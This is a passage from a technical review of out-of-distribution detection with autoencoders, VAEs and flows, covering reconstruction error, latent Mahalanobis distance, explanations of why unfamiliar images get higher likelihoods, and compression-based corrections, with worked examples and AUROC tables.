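The point (10,10) lies on the diagonal. Its code is 20/√2 = 14.1, the decoder returns (10,10), and the error is zero. The vector (1,−1) is perpendicular to the diagonal, so its code is 0, the decoder returns the origin, and the squared error is 1² + 1² = 2. Reconstruction error therefore ranks (1,−1) as more out-of-distribution, although (10,10) is ten times as far from the origin.

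The KL term, which the reconstruction score omits, can correct this. If the prior is a standard normal distribution and the encoder's mean equals the code, the mean-dependent part of the KL term is μ²/2. This is 14.1²/2 = 100 nats for (10,10) and zero for (1,−1).

How much the warning counts in the full ELBO depends on the decoder's variance. With a variance of 1, the squared error of (1,−1) costs 2/2 = 1 nat, so −ELBO ranks (10,10) as more foreign by 99 nats. With a variance of 0.01, the same error costs 100 nats and the two points tie. (The other parts of the ELBO are the same for both points.)

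The example also assumes that the encoder maps a distant point to a distant code. A neural encoder can map an out-of-distribution image to any code, including one near the centre of the prior. If the decoder then reconstructs the image accurately, both terms of the ELBO look normal. Adding the KL term back therefore does not guarantee detection either, and the ELBO scores that failed on the easy dataset pairs already included it.

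### Nonlinear autoencoders

Bouman and Heskes (2025), in *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable*, prove the general form of the linear example for principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the directions in which the data vary most, and for fully trained linear autoencoders. Any point composed only of the retained directions has zero error, so a point can lie arbitrarily far beyond the edge of the projected training data along these directions and still have zero error.

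Most autoencoders are nonlinear, but many use ReLU units, which output their input when it is positive and zero otherwise. Bouman and Heskes argue that no more units switch on or off beyond the edge of the training data, so the network acts as a linear map there and can again reconstruct distant points with small errors. They observed such regions in small networks trained on two-dimensional synthetic data. Networks of sigmoid units, which level off at high and low inputs, did not reconstruct distant points accurately in the same way. However, when the training data formed two clusters, a sigmoid network had lower error in a strip between them than on many of the training points.

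They then trained a convolutional autoencoder with two latent numbers on the MNIST digits 4, 5 and 7. To find inputs with low errors, they searched a grid of latent codes, decoded each one into an image and passed the image back through the autoencoder. The code (−4.2, −5.2) produced a shape that resembles none of the three digits, yet its error was 0.014, while the smallest error on any training image was 8.47. In a model trained on 0s and 1s, a code between the two classes produced a mixture of both digits with an error of 0.022, against a training minimum of 1.61. Two latent numbers are far too few to copy arbitrary images, so the low errors here cannot come from a network that has learned to copy any input, which is how some researchers explain good copies of anomalies.

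The gap between 0.014 and 8.47 overstates the danger. The decoder can reproduce any image it generated, whereas two latent numbers capture only the rough shape of a real handwritten digit, so every training image has some unavoidable error. The paper defines the figures as mean squared errors, but with pixel values between 0 and 1 the mean cannot exceed 1, so they are presumably sums over pixels. The experiment proves that undetectable anomalies exist, but it doesn't show that natural out-of-distribution images often resemble them. The models were also plain autoencoders, trained without a KL term to keep the latent codes near a prior.

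More important in practice, Bouman and Heskes could not predict when the failure would occur. It depended on the random seed and the choice of training digits, and in some runs the low-error regions disappeared after one pass through the training data and returned after the next. Not every such region was a problem. In the model trained on 0s and 1s, one region decoded to a slanted 1, which a user would want the model to accept. Someone who has only normal data can't tell from the errors on that data which case applies. Bouman and Heskes recommend searching the latent space for low-error anomalies before relying on a model, using gradient-based optimization when the space has too many dimensions for a grid search.

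Part of the cause is the training objective, which lowers the error on the training data but does nothing to keep it high elsewhere. *Wasserstein normalized autoencoder for anomaly detection* (2025) states that the error should rise as the density of the training data falls, a requirement that training for low error alone does not enforce. But according to *When Does Unsupervised Learning Succeed or Fail?* (2026), researchers still do not understand well enough what makes autoencoders fail at anomaly detection, or when they are reliable.

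### Adding a distance in latent space

Denouden and colleagues proposed a repair for inputs like (10,10), which the model reproduces well but encodes far from the training data. In an autoencoder trained on the digit 0, they found images of other digits with lower errors than at least 48% of the test images of 0. They therefore added the Mahalanobis distance between the input's code and the average training code:

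D_M(x) = √[ (E(x) − m)ᵀ S⁻¹ (E(x) − m) ]

Here E(x) is the code of the input, and m and S are the mean and covariance matrix of the training codes. With one latent number, the distance is how many standard deviations the code is from the mean. With several, it also accounts for correlations between the latent numbers. If the training codes in the linear example have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the point (10,10) has a distance of 14.1 and (1,−1) has a distance of 0.

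The distance restores much of the KL term that the reconstruction score discards. If the training codes have mean zero and identity covariance, half the squared distance equals the part of the KL term that depends on the encoder's mean. The distance and the KL term can differ sharply in latent coordinates that the VAE hardly uses. The encoder's means vary little in those coordinates, so dividing by their tiny variance turns a slight deviation into a large distance, while the KL term barely changes.

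Denouden and colleagues' score is a weighted sum, α·D_M + β·(reconstruction error). Each weight is one divided by the standard deviation of its term on held-out in-distribution images, so setting the weights requires no out-of-distribution images. For each training digit, they compared this sum with reconstruction error alone, at the bottleneck size where reconstruction error did best. The sum raised the AUROC for eight of the ten digits, for example from 0.861 to 0.912 for 3 and from 0.778 to 0.836 for 8. It lowered the AUROC marginally for 1, and from 0.920 to 0.802 for 5.

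Xiao and colleagues tested this score on VAEs. They call it "latent Mahalanobis distance", but the formula in their appendix is the combined score of Denouden and colleagues, with the same weights. The only change is that they use the encoder's mean as the code. The table gives the AUROCs, with one column for each training dataset.

| Foreign test images | VAE trained on CIFAR-10 | VAE trained on FashionMNIST | VAE trained on SVHN |
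|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.027 | 0.877 | 1 |
| FashionMNIST | 0.183 | – | 0.998 |
| SVHN | 0.279 | 0.995 | – |
| CIFAR-10 | – | 0.995 | 0.955 |
| KMNIST | – | 0.955 | – |
| NotMNIST | – | 0.998 | – |
| Constant images | 0.431 | 0.981 | 0.818 |
| CelebA | 0.576 | – | – |
| LSUN | 0.527 | – | – |
| Uniform noise | 0.983 | 1 | 1 |

Reconstruction error works fairly well on FashionMNIST against MNIST, with an AUROC of 0.877 compared with 0.201 for the likelihood. On CIFAR-10 against SVHN, it raises the AUROC only from 0.193 to 0.279, so the ranking is still reversed. A threshold low enough to catch 80% of the SVHN images would also flag 97% of the CIFAR-10 photographs. With the CIFAR-10 model, MNIST digits still score as more in-distribution than almost any photograph, giving an AUROC of 0.027.

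Xiao and colleagues report only the sum, so their figures don't show whether the distance, the error or both cause the failure. The sum can fail in at least two ways. An out-of-distribution image may have both a small error and a code close to the average training code, like the mixture of 0 and 1 that Bouman and Heskes found between two classes. The distance can miss such an image because a single mean and covariance cannot represent an empty region between clusters. An unusually small error may also offset an unusual code. For example, an image whose distance is 2 standard deviations above average and whose error is 3 below average gets a lower sum than a typical training image.

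Distance scores can also reverse without any reconstruction, ranking anomalies as more normal than normal images. *Testing the Test* (2026) treated nine CIFAR-10 classes as normal and held out the tenth as the anomaly, using standard scorers such as the distance to the nearest training examples. On raw pixels, the AUROC was above chance for some held-out classes and below chance for others.

### Where reconstruction scores work

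A large reconstruction error can be informative even when a small one is not. Reconstruction error therefore suits searches for unusual items in a large collection, where missing some is acceptable. *Autoencoder-based framework for anomaly detection in stellar spectra* (2026) applies ten autoencoders to spectra of stars and selects the spectra with the largest errors. Since nobody has labelled all the anomalies in such a collection, the result is little guide to how many the method missed.

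Reconstruction-based scores have also done well in labelled tests on restricted kinds of data. An and Cho trained a VAE only on normal network traffic, and its reconstruction probability detected four types of attack with AUROCs between 0.777 and 0.944.

In *Enclosing Prototypical Variational Autoencoder for Explainable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Orglmeister, Bochinski and colleagues (2025) used images from a camera on a German commuter train. An automatic detector marked regions as people or trains, and human annotators checked them. The VAE trained on 60% of the 8,351 images of people and 8,340 images of trains. The out-of-distribution test images were 5,001 false detections, which showed neither.

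Orglmeister and colleagues combine two measurements in their score. The first is a reconstruction error called LPIPS, which compares the original and the copy by the features that a pretrained network extracts, so it responds less to exact pixel values than squared error does. The second depends on how close the image's code is to a learned prototype of each class. They put both on a common scale and take the larger one, so an accurate copy cannot cancel out an unusual code as it can in a sum. The AUROC was 0.879 or 0.888, depending on the distance measure, which put the method among the best they compared.

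Besides reconstruction, this success depended on training with class labels and a loss that kept the codes of each class close to its prototype. Orglmeister and colleagues mention that squared error generally performed worse than LPIPS as a score, but they do not give the figures. The railway images are not public, so others cannot check the result directly.

They attribute the good result to the similarity of the railway images, which show people and trains from the same angles in much the same light. On public benchmarks, the method's AUROC was at least 0.999 for models trained on MNIST, although plain likelihood also does very well there. For models trained on CIFAR-100, it fell to 0.742 on clearly different datasets and 0.653 on similar ones.

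## Why can unfamiliar images receive a higher likelihood than familiar ones?

The average log-likelihood a model gives a dataset depends on how well the model fits the data and how varied the data are. Training can only improve the fit, so an unfamiliar dataset with little variety may get a higher average than the training data. Researchers have also attributed this reversal to errors in the model, the decoder distribution, features that different datasets share, and a badly fitting prior. Most of these explanations can be true at the same time.

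### Low entropy

The entropy of a distribution q, written H(q), is the average of −log q(y) over samples y from q. Predictable data have low entropy and varied data have high entropy. Let p_θ be the model. Adding and subtracting log q(y) inside the average gives

average of log p_θ(y) = −KL( q ‖ p_θ ) − H(q)

People normally use this textbook identity to justify training by maximum likelihood, because the entropy of the training data is constant and raising the likelihood therefore lowers the KL divergence. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2021), in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection*, point out that entropy differs between datasets. If the training data come from p and foreign data come from q, the foreign data have the higher average likelihood whenever KL(q ‖ p_θ) + H(q) is smaller than KL(p ‖ p_θ) + H(p). Foreign data with much lower entropy can therefore receive a higher likelihood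 even if the model fits them much worse.

Unfamiliar data can receive a higher likelihood even when the model is perfect. Suppose the training data come from a standard Gaussian in 784 dimensions, the number of pixels in an MNIST image, and the model is exactly that Gaussian. The foreign data come from N(0, 0.25 I), which has the same mean but half the standard deviation. The model's log-density is a constant minus ‖x‖²/2. The squared length ‖x‖² averages 784 for the training distribution and 196 for the foreign one, so the foreign data's log-likelihood is (784 − 196)/2 = 294 nats higher on average. In the identity, this difference equals the 784 log 2 = 543 nats by which the foreign data's entropy is lower, minus the KL divergence of 249 nats.

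Foreign inputs can have a higher average without most of them scoring higher, so Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem add a bound based on Chebyshev's inequality. If μ is the gap between the averages and σ² is the sum of the two variances, a random foreign input has a higher likelihood than a random in-distribution input with probability at least 1 − σ²/μ². In the example, the variances are 392 and 24.5, so this probability is at least 0.995 and the AUROC is at most 0.005. Swapping the two Gaussians removes the problem, as swapping the image datasets does. A perfect model of N(0, 0.25 I) gives data from N(0, I) a log-likelihood 1,176 nats lower on average than data from N(0, 0.25 I).

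Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem ran no experiments, and the entropy of an image dataset is hard to estimate. But the likelihoods that Nalisnick and colleagues published in 2018 allow a partial check, because the entropy cancels when two models score the same dataset. SVHN images average 2.06 bits per dimension under a Glow trained on SVHN and 2.39 under the Glow trained on CIFAR-10, so the CIFAR-10 model fits them worse by 0.33 bits per dimension, or about 1,020 bits per image. CIFAR-10 images average 3.46 under that same model, so the gap would have to be about four times as large for SVHN to receive the lower likelihood.

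Nalisnick and colleagues had themselves arrived at a related explanation from the variance of the pixels. They approximated a model's log-density around the mean of the data by a quadratic function. If two datasets share the same mean x₀, the foreign data's advantage in average log-likelihood is then roughly

½ Tr[ ∇² log p_θ(x₀) · (Σ_q − Σ_p) ]

Here ∇² log p_θ(x₀) is the matrix of second derivatives, Σ_q and Σ_p are the covariance matrices of the foreign and the training data, and Tr adds up the diagonal. In the Gaussian example, the second derivatives are −1 and each variance is 0.75 smaller, which again gives ½ × 784 × 0.75 = 294. For a Glow restricted to steps that stretch space equally everywhere, the formula gives a higher likelihood to the dataset with the smaller variance, whatever the parameters. SVHN has roughly the same mean as CIFAR-10 and a smaller variance in all three colour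 channels, so Nalisnick and colleagues conclude that it "sits inside of" CIFAR-10. Pulling pixel values towards mid-grey raised the likelihood of both datasets, as the formula predicts. However, the approximation holds only near the mean, and Nalisnick and colleagues worked out its sign only for this restricted type of flow.

Kim and Yoon (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, changed the entropy of SVHN images directly by adding Gaussian noise, then scored the images with Glow models trained on CIFAR-10 and on CelebA. The AUROC was very low with hardly any noise, rose steadily with the noise level, and came close to 1 once the standard deviation exceeded about 0.01. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, that is about 2.5 of the 256 grey levels. The experiment does not isolate the effect of entropy, because noise also makes an image less like the training photographs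 and so may increase the KL divergence.

Entropy may also explain why the likelihood from a VAE trained on FashionMNIST detects the intricate characters of KMNIST better than MNIST digits. *Out-of-distribution Detection via Frequency-regularized Generative Models* (2022) reports AUROCs of 0.630 for KMNIST and 0.165 for MNIST.

But simplicity is not enough for a high likelihood. Inverting the grey scale of every image adds no detail, and it leaves the dataset's entropy unchanged because different images stay different. Under the identity, any shift in the average log-likelihood must therefore come from the KL divergence. Inverting the Omniglot characters reversed the ranking for the FashionMNIST model of Havtorn and colleagues. FashionMNIST images have black backgrounds, so thin strokes fit the model far better on black than on white.

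### Typical sets or estimation error?

In high dimensions, the point with the highest density can be very unlike a typical sample. The standard Gaussian in 784 dimensions has its highest density at the mean, but its samples lie about √784 = 28 from the mean, and these distances have a standard deviation of only 0.7. Very little of the probability lies near the mean because the volume there is so small. The foreign data in the example lie about 14 from the mean, where the density is higher than at 28, but the model would practically never generate such a point.

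*Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) suggests that image models behave in the same way. Its explanation uses the typical set, which for single inputs is every x whose −log p_θ(x) is within a small ε of the model's entropy. For the 784-dimensional standard Gaussian, this means ½ |784 − ‖x‖²| ≤ ε. Nearly all samples from a model fall in its typical set, but the point of highest density may fall outside it. Nalisnick and colleagues had observed that a model trained on CIFAR-10 never generates images that look like the house numbers in SVHN, although it gives SVHN a higher likelihood than CIFAR-10. Likewise, a FashionMNIST model never generated an all-black image, although that image had the highest density of any input they tried. The paper turns this idea into a test that flags unusually high likelihoods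 as well as low ones.

Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, argue that the reversal is more plausibly due to an error in the model than to typicality. Typicality can explain the reversal without model error only if house numbers really do have a high likelihood under the distribution that CIFAR-10 comes from. The supports of the two distributions, meaning the sets of images each can produce, would then have to overlap, so that a house number is a possible but extremely rare draw from CIFAR-10. Zhang and colleagues consider this implausible, because nobody would expect a house number from CIFAR-10 even in an infinite sample.

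They also show that if the supports overlap, no test can separate the two distributions without error, and a wrong model can detect foreign inputs better than a perfect one. Suppose there are three possible images, which the training distribution produces with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the foreign distribution with probabilities 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. A perfect model rates the first image as the most likely, although it is also the most common foreign one, and the model's AUROC is 0.355. A model proportional to the ratio of training to foreign probabilities assigns 0.11, 0.53 and 0.36, which is badly wrong, but its AUROC is 0.655. These consequences are odd, but they don't show that the supports of real datasets are disjoint. That claim still depends on the intuition about infinite samples.

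If the supports are disjoint, a perfect model gives every unfamiliar image a likelihood of zero and detects all of them. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem concede that KL(q ‖ p_θ) in their identity would then be infinite. Since nobody observes likelihoods of zero, they accept that imperfect fit is probably part of the cause.

A tiny error in the model's distribution is enough to give unfamiliar images a higher likelihood. Suppose a model fits CIFAR-10 as well as the real Glow but gives house numbers no probability, and we modify it to sample from a Glow trained on SVHN with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. The SVHN model assigns a house number 2.06 bits per dimension, or about 6,320 bits per image, and the tiny mixing probability adds 1,000 bits. The total is about 2.38 bits per dimension, almost the same as the 2.39 of the real CIFAR-10 model and far below the 3.46 for the photographs. In practice, the modified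 model would never generate a house number, and its likelihood on held-out photographs would be practically unchanged. A good fit to the training distribution therefore does not prevent the reversal.

The calculation also narrows the disagreement between the two sides. Zhang and colleagues note in a footnote that the typicality paper discusses the model's typical set, while later authors applied the argument to the data distribution. Images of house numbers can lie outside the model's typical set, have a high likelihood under the model and be impossible under the true distribution, all at the same time.

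Flows, autoregressive models and VAEs mistakenly favour the same datasets. Estimation error alone does not explain this pattern, but differences in entropy explain which datasets are favoured. If a model mistakenly assigns the same small total probability to a varied collection of images and a less varied one, each image in the less varied collection gets a much higher probability because the total is spread over fewer images.

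Other work gives some support to both sides. *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (2020) reports that the odd behaviour of likelihoods also occurs outside deep generative models. But it finds that some deep models estimate densities inaccurately at out-of-distribution points, sometimes even when they rank the outliers correctly. *Bayesian Variational Autoencoders for Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2019) attributes the unreliable likelihoods to training a single model. Many models fit the training data about equally well, and maximum likelihood picks one without regard to how it behaves on other data. If the errors were independent from one model to the next, averaging should reduce them. But when Nalisnick and colleagues averaged the likelihoods of five separately trained Glow models, the reversal hardly changed.

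Typicality tests can also miss unfamiliar images. The point (1, 1, …, 1) in 784 dimensions has a squared length of exactly 784, so it belongs to the typical set of the standard Gaussian for any ε, although nobody would expect a sample with 784 equal coordinates. Zhang and colleagues prove more generally that for practically any score, some foreign distribution produces the same range of scores as the training data, so the score detects it no better than guessing. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem note that low entropy and a poor fit can also cancel each other, which leaves foreign images with ordinary likelihoods. This might explain why the AUROC is close to 0.5 for LSUN and CelebA under a CIFAR-10 VAE.

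### Density, dimension and coordinates

A density is a probability per unit of volume, so a region can have a very high density and almost no probability if it is thin enough. *The Signal in the Noise* (Bomatter, Geary and Gouk, 2026) describes a 2024 proposal by Kamkari and colleagues that uses this fact to pair the likelihood with an estimate of the local intrinsic dimension, which is roughly the number of independent directions in which an image can change and still be something the model might generate. An unfamiliar image with a high likelihood and a low local dimension lies in a region of negligible probability.

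The effect grows quickly with the number of missing directions. Suppose the model's distribution has a standard deviation of 1 in some directions and 0.01 in the rest. Replacing a wide direction with a thin one raises the peak density by a factor of 100, or 4.6 nats. A region with 40 wide directions then has a peak density 46 nats higher than a region with 50 wide directions and the same total probability. Even if the first region's total probability is smaller by a factor of e³⁰, its peak density is still 16 nats higher.

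Local dimension resembles entropy, but applies to a single image instead of a whole dataset. Kim and Yoon group it with file size after compression as a measure of image complexity. According to Bomatter and colleagues, estimating it for a flow requires the full Jacobian matrix, which is feasible for Glow but takes too much computation to be practical for modern flow models.

Some generative models confine their probability to a lower-dimensional surface, so they have no density in the full pixel space and the entropy identity does not apply to them directly. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem cite flows of this type that were trained on FashionMNIST and correctly gave MNIST lower likelihoods. They conjecture that such models are less sensitive to entropy, but did not test this.

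Volume also depends on the coordinates. Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, consider an invertible function f that re-expresses every input. The density at f(x) equals p(x) divided by the absolute value of the Jacobian determinant of f at x. They argue that, because f loses no information, an ideal method should flag the same inputs before and after the change, but density-based methods do not meet this requirement.

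Suppose a number x between 0 and 1 has density 2x. The density is 1.8 at x = 0.9 and 0.2 at x = 0.1, so 0.1 looks more anomalous. If someone records x⁴ instead, the density at the same two points becomes 0.62 and 50, and 0.9 looks more anomalous. With x², the density is 1 everywhere, so no point looks more anomalous than another. Le Lan and Dinh show that a suitable change of coordinates can make practically any continuous distribution uniform. A typicality test then fails too, because every input has exactly the average log-density.

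The ranking in the Gaussian example also reverses if we express the same inputs and the same perfect model in spherical coordinates, which describe a point by its distance r from the mean and a set of angles. This change multiplies the density by r⁷⁸³ and by a factor that depends only on the angles. The angles follow the same distribution in both datasets, but the typical distance is 28 for the training data and 14 for the foreign data. The log-likelihood of the training data therefore rises by 783 log 2 = 543 nats relative to that of the foreign data, from 294 nats below it to 249 nats above it.

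Le Lan and Dinh assume that the density is positive everywhere. If unfamiliar inputs had zero density, no change of coordinates would make it positive, so their argument does not answer Zhang and colleagues. It also applies only to continuous densities. A PixelCNN or a VAE with a categorical decoder assigns probabilities to 8-bit images, and relabelling the 256 values does not change those probabilities. Yet both kinds of model assign higher likelihoods to SVHN than to CIFAR-10. Coordinate dependence is a good reason to distrust density rankings, but it cannot cause the reversal in these models.

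### Brightness and the decoder distribution

Part of a VAE's likelihood depends on the choice of decoder distribution, which has nothing to do with how familiar the image is. *Robust outlier detection by de-biasing VAE likelihoods* (Chauhan, Mohan U and colleagues, 2021) examines the score an image gets if the decoder reproduces it perfectly. For some decoder distributions, this score depends on how bright the pixels are.

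With a Bernoulli decoder, a pixel of value x has its highest log-likelihood when the decoder outputs exactly x, and that maximum is x log x + (1 − x) log(1 − x). This is 0 for a black or white pixel and −log 2 = −0.693 for a mid-grey one. A perfectly reconstructed all-black image of 784 pixels therefore has a log-likelihood of 0 nats, while a perfectly reconstructed mid-grey image has −543. Even if the decoder outputs 0.05 instead of 0 at every pixel, the black image's log-likelihood falls only to −40 nats, which is still about 500 higher than the grey image's.

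| Decoder distribution | Perfect copy of an all-black image | Perfect copy of an all-mid-grey image |
|---|---|---|
| Bernoulli | 0 nats | −543 nats |
| Continuous Bernoulli | positive, with no upper limit | 0 nats |
| Categorical | 0 nats | 0 nats |
| Gaussian with fixed variance | the same constant | the same constant |

Chauhan and colleagues trained a VAE with a continuous Bernoulli decoder on FashionMNIST and found the usual reversal, with MNIST images receiving higher likelihoods than FashionMNIST images. Among the clothes, likelihoods were highest for images with many black pixels and lowest for those with many grey pixels. They then scored artificial images of a single shade, ranging from black to white. The likelihood followed a U-shaped curve, lowest for grey, that nearly matched the theoretical curve for perfect reconstruction. MNIST digits are mostly white strokes on a black background,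 so they get high scores even though they don't resemble clothes.

A VAE with a categorical decoder trained on CelebA produced a similar U-shaped curve, although this type of decoder should not have the problem. It can put all its probability on the correct value of each pixel, which gives 0 nats for any image. Chauhan and colleagues explain that a decoder never does this in practice. It concentrates its probability on the correct value for pixels near black or white, but also spreads it over neighbouring values for mid-grey pixels.

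One reason may be that a pixel value at the end of the scale has neighbours on only one side. Suppose the decoder spreads probability equally over all values within five grey levels of the true one. For a pixel of value 128, that range contains 11 values, so the log-likelihood is log(1/11), while for a pixel of value 0 it contains only six, so the log-likelihood is log(1/6). The difference is 0.61 nats per pixel value, or about 1,860 nats over a colour image with 3,072 values.

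Contrast also affects likelihood, in a direction that depends on the decoder. High-contrast images score higher with the continuous Bernoulli, and the CelebA faces with the highest likelihoods had dark backgrounds that contrasted strongly with the face. With the categorical decoder, low-contrast images score higher because the VAE reconstructs them better. This agrees with what Nalisnick and colleagues saw when they greyed images for Glow. Two VAEs trained on the same photographs could therefore give high likelihoods to different unfamiliar images just because their decoder distributions differ.

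The best evidence for this explanation is that removing the bias changes the ranking. Chauhan and colleagues standardized the contrast, then subtracted the log-likelihood of a perfect reconstruction from each image's score, and the AUROC for FashionMNIST against MNIST became perfect. But brightness can't explain every reversal. The formula for the Bernoulli decoder doesn't apply to Glow, which has the same failures without such a decoder. It also can't explain the Omniglot result, because it gives x and 1 − x the same score.

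### Shared low-level features

The KL divergence between house numbers and a model of photographs is small for images that look so different. Havtorn and colleagues argue that the two kinds of image differ mainly in what they show, while most of the likelihood comes from details they share, such as edges.

They tested this by training one hierarchical VAE on FashionMNIST and another on MNIST. They gave both models the same images and measured the correlation between the features in corresponding layers of the two encoders. The correlation was strong in the early layers, even though the models were trained on different datasets, and fell in later layers. Features that are much the same whichever dataset the model was trained on are little help in identifying which dataset an image belongs to.

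In a second experiment, Havtorn and colleagues examined what the upper layers contain. They took the upper latent variables from the encoder but drew the lower ones from the prior, so that the model had to fill in the details itself. In a model trained on CelebA, a face's sunglasses turned into ordinary glasses and then disappeared as more layers came from the prior. In the FashionMNIST model, reconstructions of MNIST digits looked more and more like clothes, although the same model had copied the digits well when all the layers came from the encoder. The model therefore contains the information that separates digits from clothes, but this information has little influence on the likelihood.

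Part of the reason is that the KL term sums the contributions of all the coordinates in every layer, so large layers dominate it. Suppose three layers, from bottom to top, have 1,000, 100 and 10 coordinates, and each coordinate contributes 0.5 nats. The layers then contribute 500, 50 and 5 nats. If an unfamiliar image doubles the top layer's contribution, the KL term rises by 5 nats, but a 1% fall in the bottom layer's contribution cancels this. Hierarchical VAEs usually have their smallest layers at the top, where the information about content tends to be.

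Flows seem to have a similar weakness. *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2020) found that flows learn correlations between nearby pixels and general-purpose transformations that are not specific to the training images. A recent experiment by Kim and Yoon is consistent with this. They used a separate network, pretrained on a large image collection, to measure how much each test image resembles the training images, and added more noise to images with less resemblance. The flow then scored the noisy images. Detection worked about as well when they gave the flow only the noise. In that variant, all information about the image's content came from the pretrained network, and the flow's likelihood did little more than measure the amount of noise.

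Shared features can explain why unfamiliar images don't receive a much lower likelihood than familiar ones, but not why they receive a higher one. A model that had learned only generic features should fit both datasets about equally well, and which dataset received the higher likelihood would depend on their entropies. The correlation experiment also covers only one pair of datasets, both in the same format, and a correlation between features does not measure how much those features add to the likelihood.

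### A prior that does not fit

The KL term of an ordinary VAE has another weakness, which has to do with the prior. Let q(z) be the distribution of latent vectors that results from encoding every image in a dataset, called the aggregated posterior. Averaged over the dataset, the KL term splits exactly into two parts:

average of KL( q(z|x) ‖ p(z) ) = I(x, z) + KL( q(z) ‖ p(z) )

The mutual information I(x, z) measures how much a latent vector reveals about which image it came from. The other part measures how far the codes of the whole dataset are from the prior. Li, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Resultant*, use this split to write the average ELBO as

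average ELBO = −KL( q(z) ‖ p(z) ) − [ H(x) + I(x, z) − Î(x, z) ]

Here H(x) is the entropy of the dataset, and Î(x, z) is a version of the mutual information that uses the decoder's posterior in place of the encoder's distribution. The equation holds exactly only if that posterior is p_θ(x|z) p(z) divided by the data distribution instead of the model's own p_θ(x). Î therefore also depends on how badly the model fits the data, so the bracket does not measure only entropy and information.

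A foreign dataset gains likelihood when its codes fit the prior better than the training codes do. Suppose the latent space has one dimension and the training codes cluster around −1 and +1, with a standard deviation of 0.2 in each cluster. Together, these codes have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1.04, close to those of the standard Gaussian prior. A foreign image with a code of 0 falls in the gap between the clusters, yet the prior's log density is 0.5 nats higher there than at −1 or +1. If the prior matched the actual distribution of training codes, its log density at 0 would be 11.8 nats lower than at the centre of either cluster.

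As evidence, Li and colleagues plotted latent codes in two dimensions for a VAE trained on FashionMNIST. The codes of MNIST digits were clearly separate from those of clothes but mixed with samples from the prior. Such plots do not preserve distances reliably, but Li and colleagues also report a quantitative check in which they replace the prior after training with a distribution fitted to the training codes.

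The mismatch between the prior and the training codes is probably too small to account for the largest reversals. In the CIFAR-10 VAE of Xiao and colleagues, which has 100 latent coordinates, SVHN images have a higher likelihood than CIFAR-10 images by 0.49 bits per dimension, or about 1,040 nats per image. To produce that gap by itself, the prior would have to fit the training codes worse than the SVHN codes by more than 10 nats per coordinate. A shift of 4.5 standard deviations in every coordinate would lower the prior's log-density by about that much, and training penalizes such shifts directly. Results from Glow also count against this explanation. When Nalisnick and colleagues split Glow's log-likelihood into its two terms, the density of the latent vector was slightly lower for SVHN than for CIFAR-10. The Jacobian term caused the reversal, although flows in which that term is constant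 also showed one.

Li and colleagues write that the ultimate reason for the paradox remains unresolved and that their work cannot settle it.

### Which explanations fit together

Most of the explanations address different terms of the identity for the average log-likelihood. Simple images have low entropy, which raises their average log-likelihood. Shared low-level features keep the KL divergence small, and estimation error keeps it finite if the supports are disjoint. Typicality and local dimension describe the same situation in terms of volume. Simple images can have a high density but occupy so little volume that the model almost never generates them.

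The explanations contradict each other only on whether the true distribution of the training data can produce house numbers. If it can, even a perfect model might rank them too high; if it cannot, every reversal on this pair is a modelling error. No finite dataset can settle this, because it cannot distinguish a probability of zero from one of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. The answer makes little difference to someone who has to use an existing model, because the likelihoods are misleading either way.

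Two of the explanations apply only to models with latent variables and a decoder. The exact brightness bias requires a Bernoulli or continuous Bernoulli decoder, and prior mismatch requires an encoder whose codes can deviate from the prior. The dominance of large layers in the KL term applies to even fewer models, because it requires a hierarchy of latent variables. The bias that Chauhan and colleagues measured with a categorical decoder may also occur in other models, because a PixelCNN with categorical outputs could also be less certain about mid-grey pixels, but they demonstrated it only for VAEs.

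## Can the likelihood be corrected for simple images and a badly fitting prior?

If simple images get high likelihoods because they have low entropy, a score could estimate how simple each image is and compensate for it. Other corrections compare the VAE with a second model that has learned only low-level statistics, remove the effects of brightness and contrast, or replace the prior. Each correction assumes something about images or about the out-of-distribution data, and tends to fail where that assumption is false.

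### Subtracting the compressed length

A simple image makes a small file. Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019), in *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models*, compress each image without loss, using PNG, JPEG2000 or the newer FLIF format. They leave out the file header and divide the number of bits by the number of values in the image, d, which gives a length L(x) in bits per dimension. Their score subtracts this length from the negative log-likelihood in the same unit:

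S(x) = −(1/d) log₂ p(x) − L(x)

They chose this correction because file size and likelihood are closely related. For models trained on CIFAR-10, the correlation between compressed length and log-likelihood was between −0.90 and −0.96 across twelve datasets. File size alone also failed on CIFAR-10 against SVHN, with an AUROC of 0.077, compared with 0.083 for the likelihood.

The score is also a likelihood ratio. A lossless code that uses b bits for an image corresponds to a probability of 2⁻ᵇ, so the compressor acts as a general-purpose model of images, p₀. Serrà and colleagues expect the trained model to assign a higher probability than the compressor to images like its training data, and a lower one to all others. In-distribution images would then have negative scores and out-of-distribution images positive ones, so zero could serve as a threshold.

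The entropy identity shows what the subtraction achieves. Averaged over a dataset with distribution q, both terms contain the entropy of q, which cancels:

average of S(x) = (1/d) [ KL( q ‖ p_θ ) − KL( q ‖ p₀ ) ]

The correction therefore removes the entropy completely with any compressor, but it adds a new error by lowering the scores of out-of-distribution images that the compressor compresses poorly, which makes them look more familiar. PNG predicts each pixel from its neighbours and searches for repeated sequences, while JPEG2000 describes an image by its detail at several scales. The two formats rest on different assumptions about what images usually look like.

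Serrà and colleagues tested the score on Glow and PixelCNN++, an improved PixelCNN, but not on VAEs. Xiao and colleagues later did so, with these AUROCs:

| Dataset pair | Likelihood | Corrected with PNG | Corrected with JPEG2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 against MNIST | 0.008 | 0.994 | 0.988 |
| CIFAR-10 against SVHN | 0.193 | 0.912 | 0.908 |
| CIFAR-10 against constant images | 0.258 | 1 | 1 |
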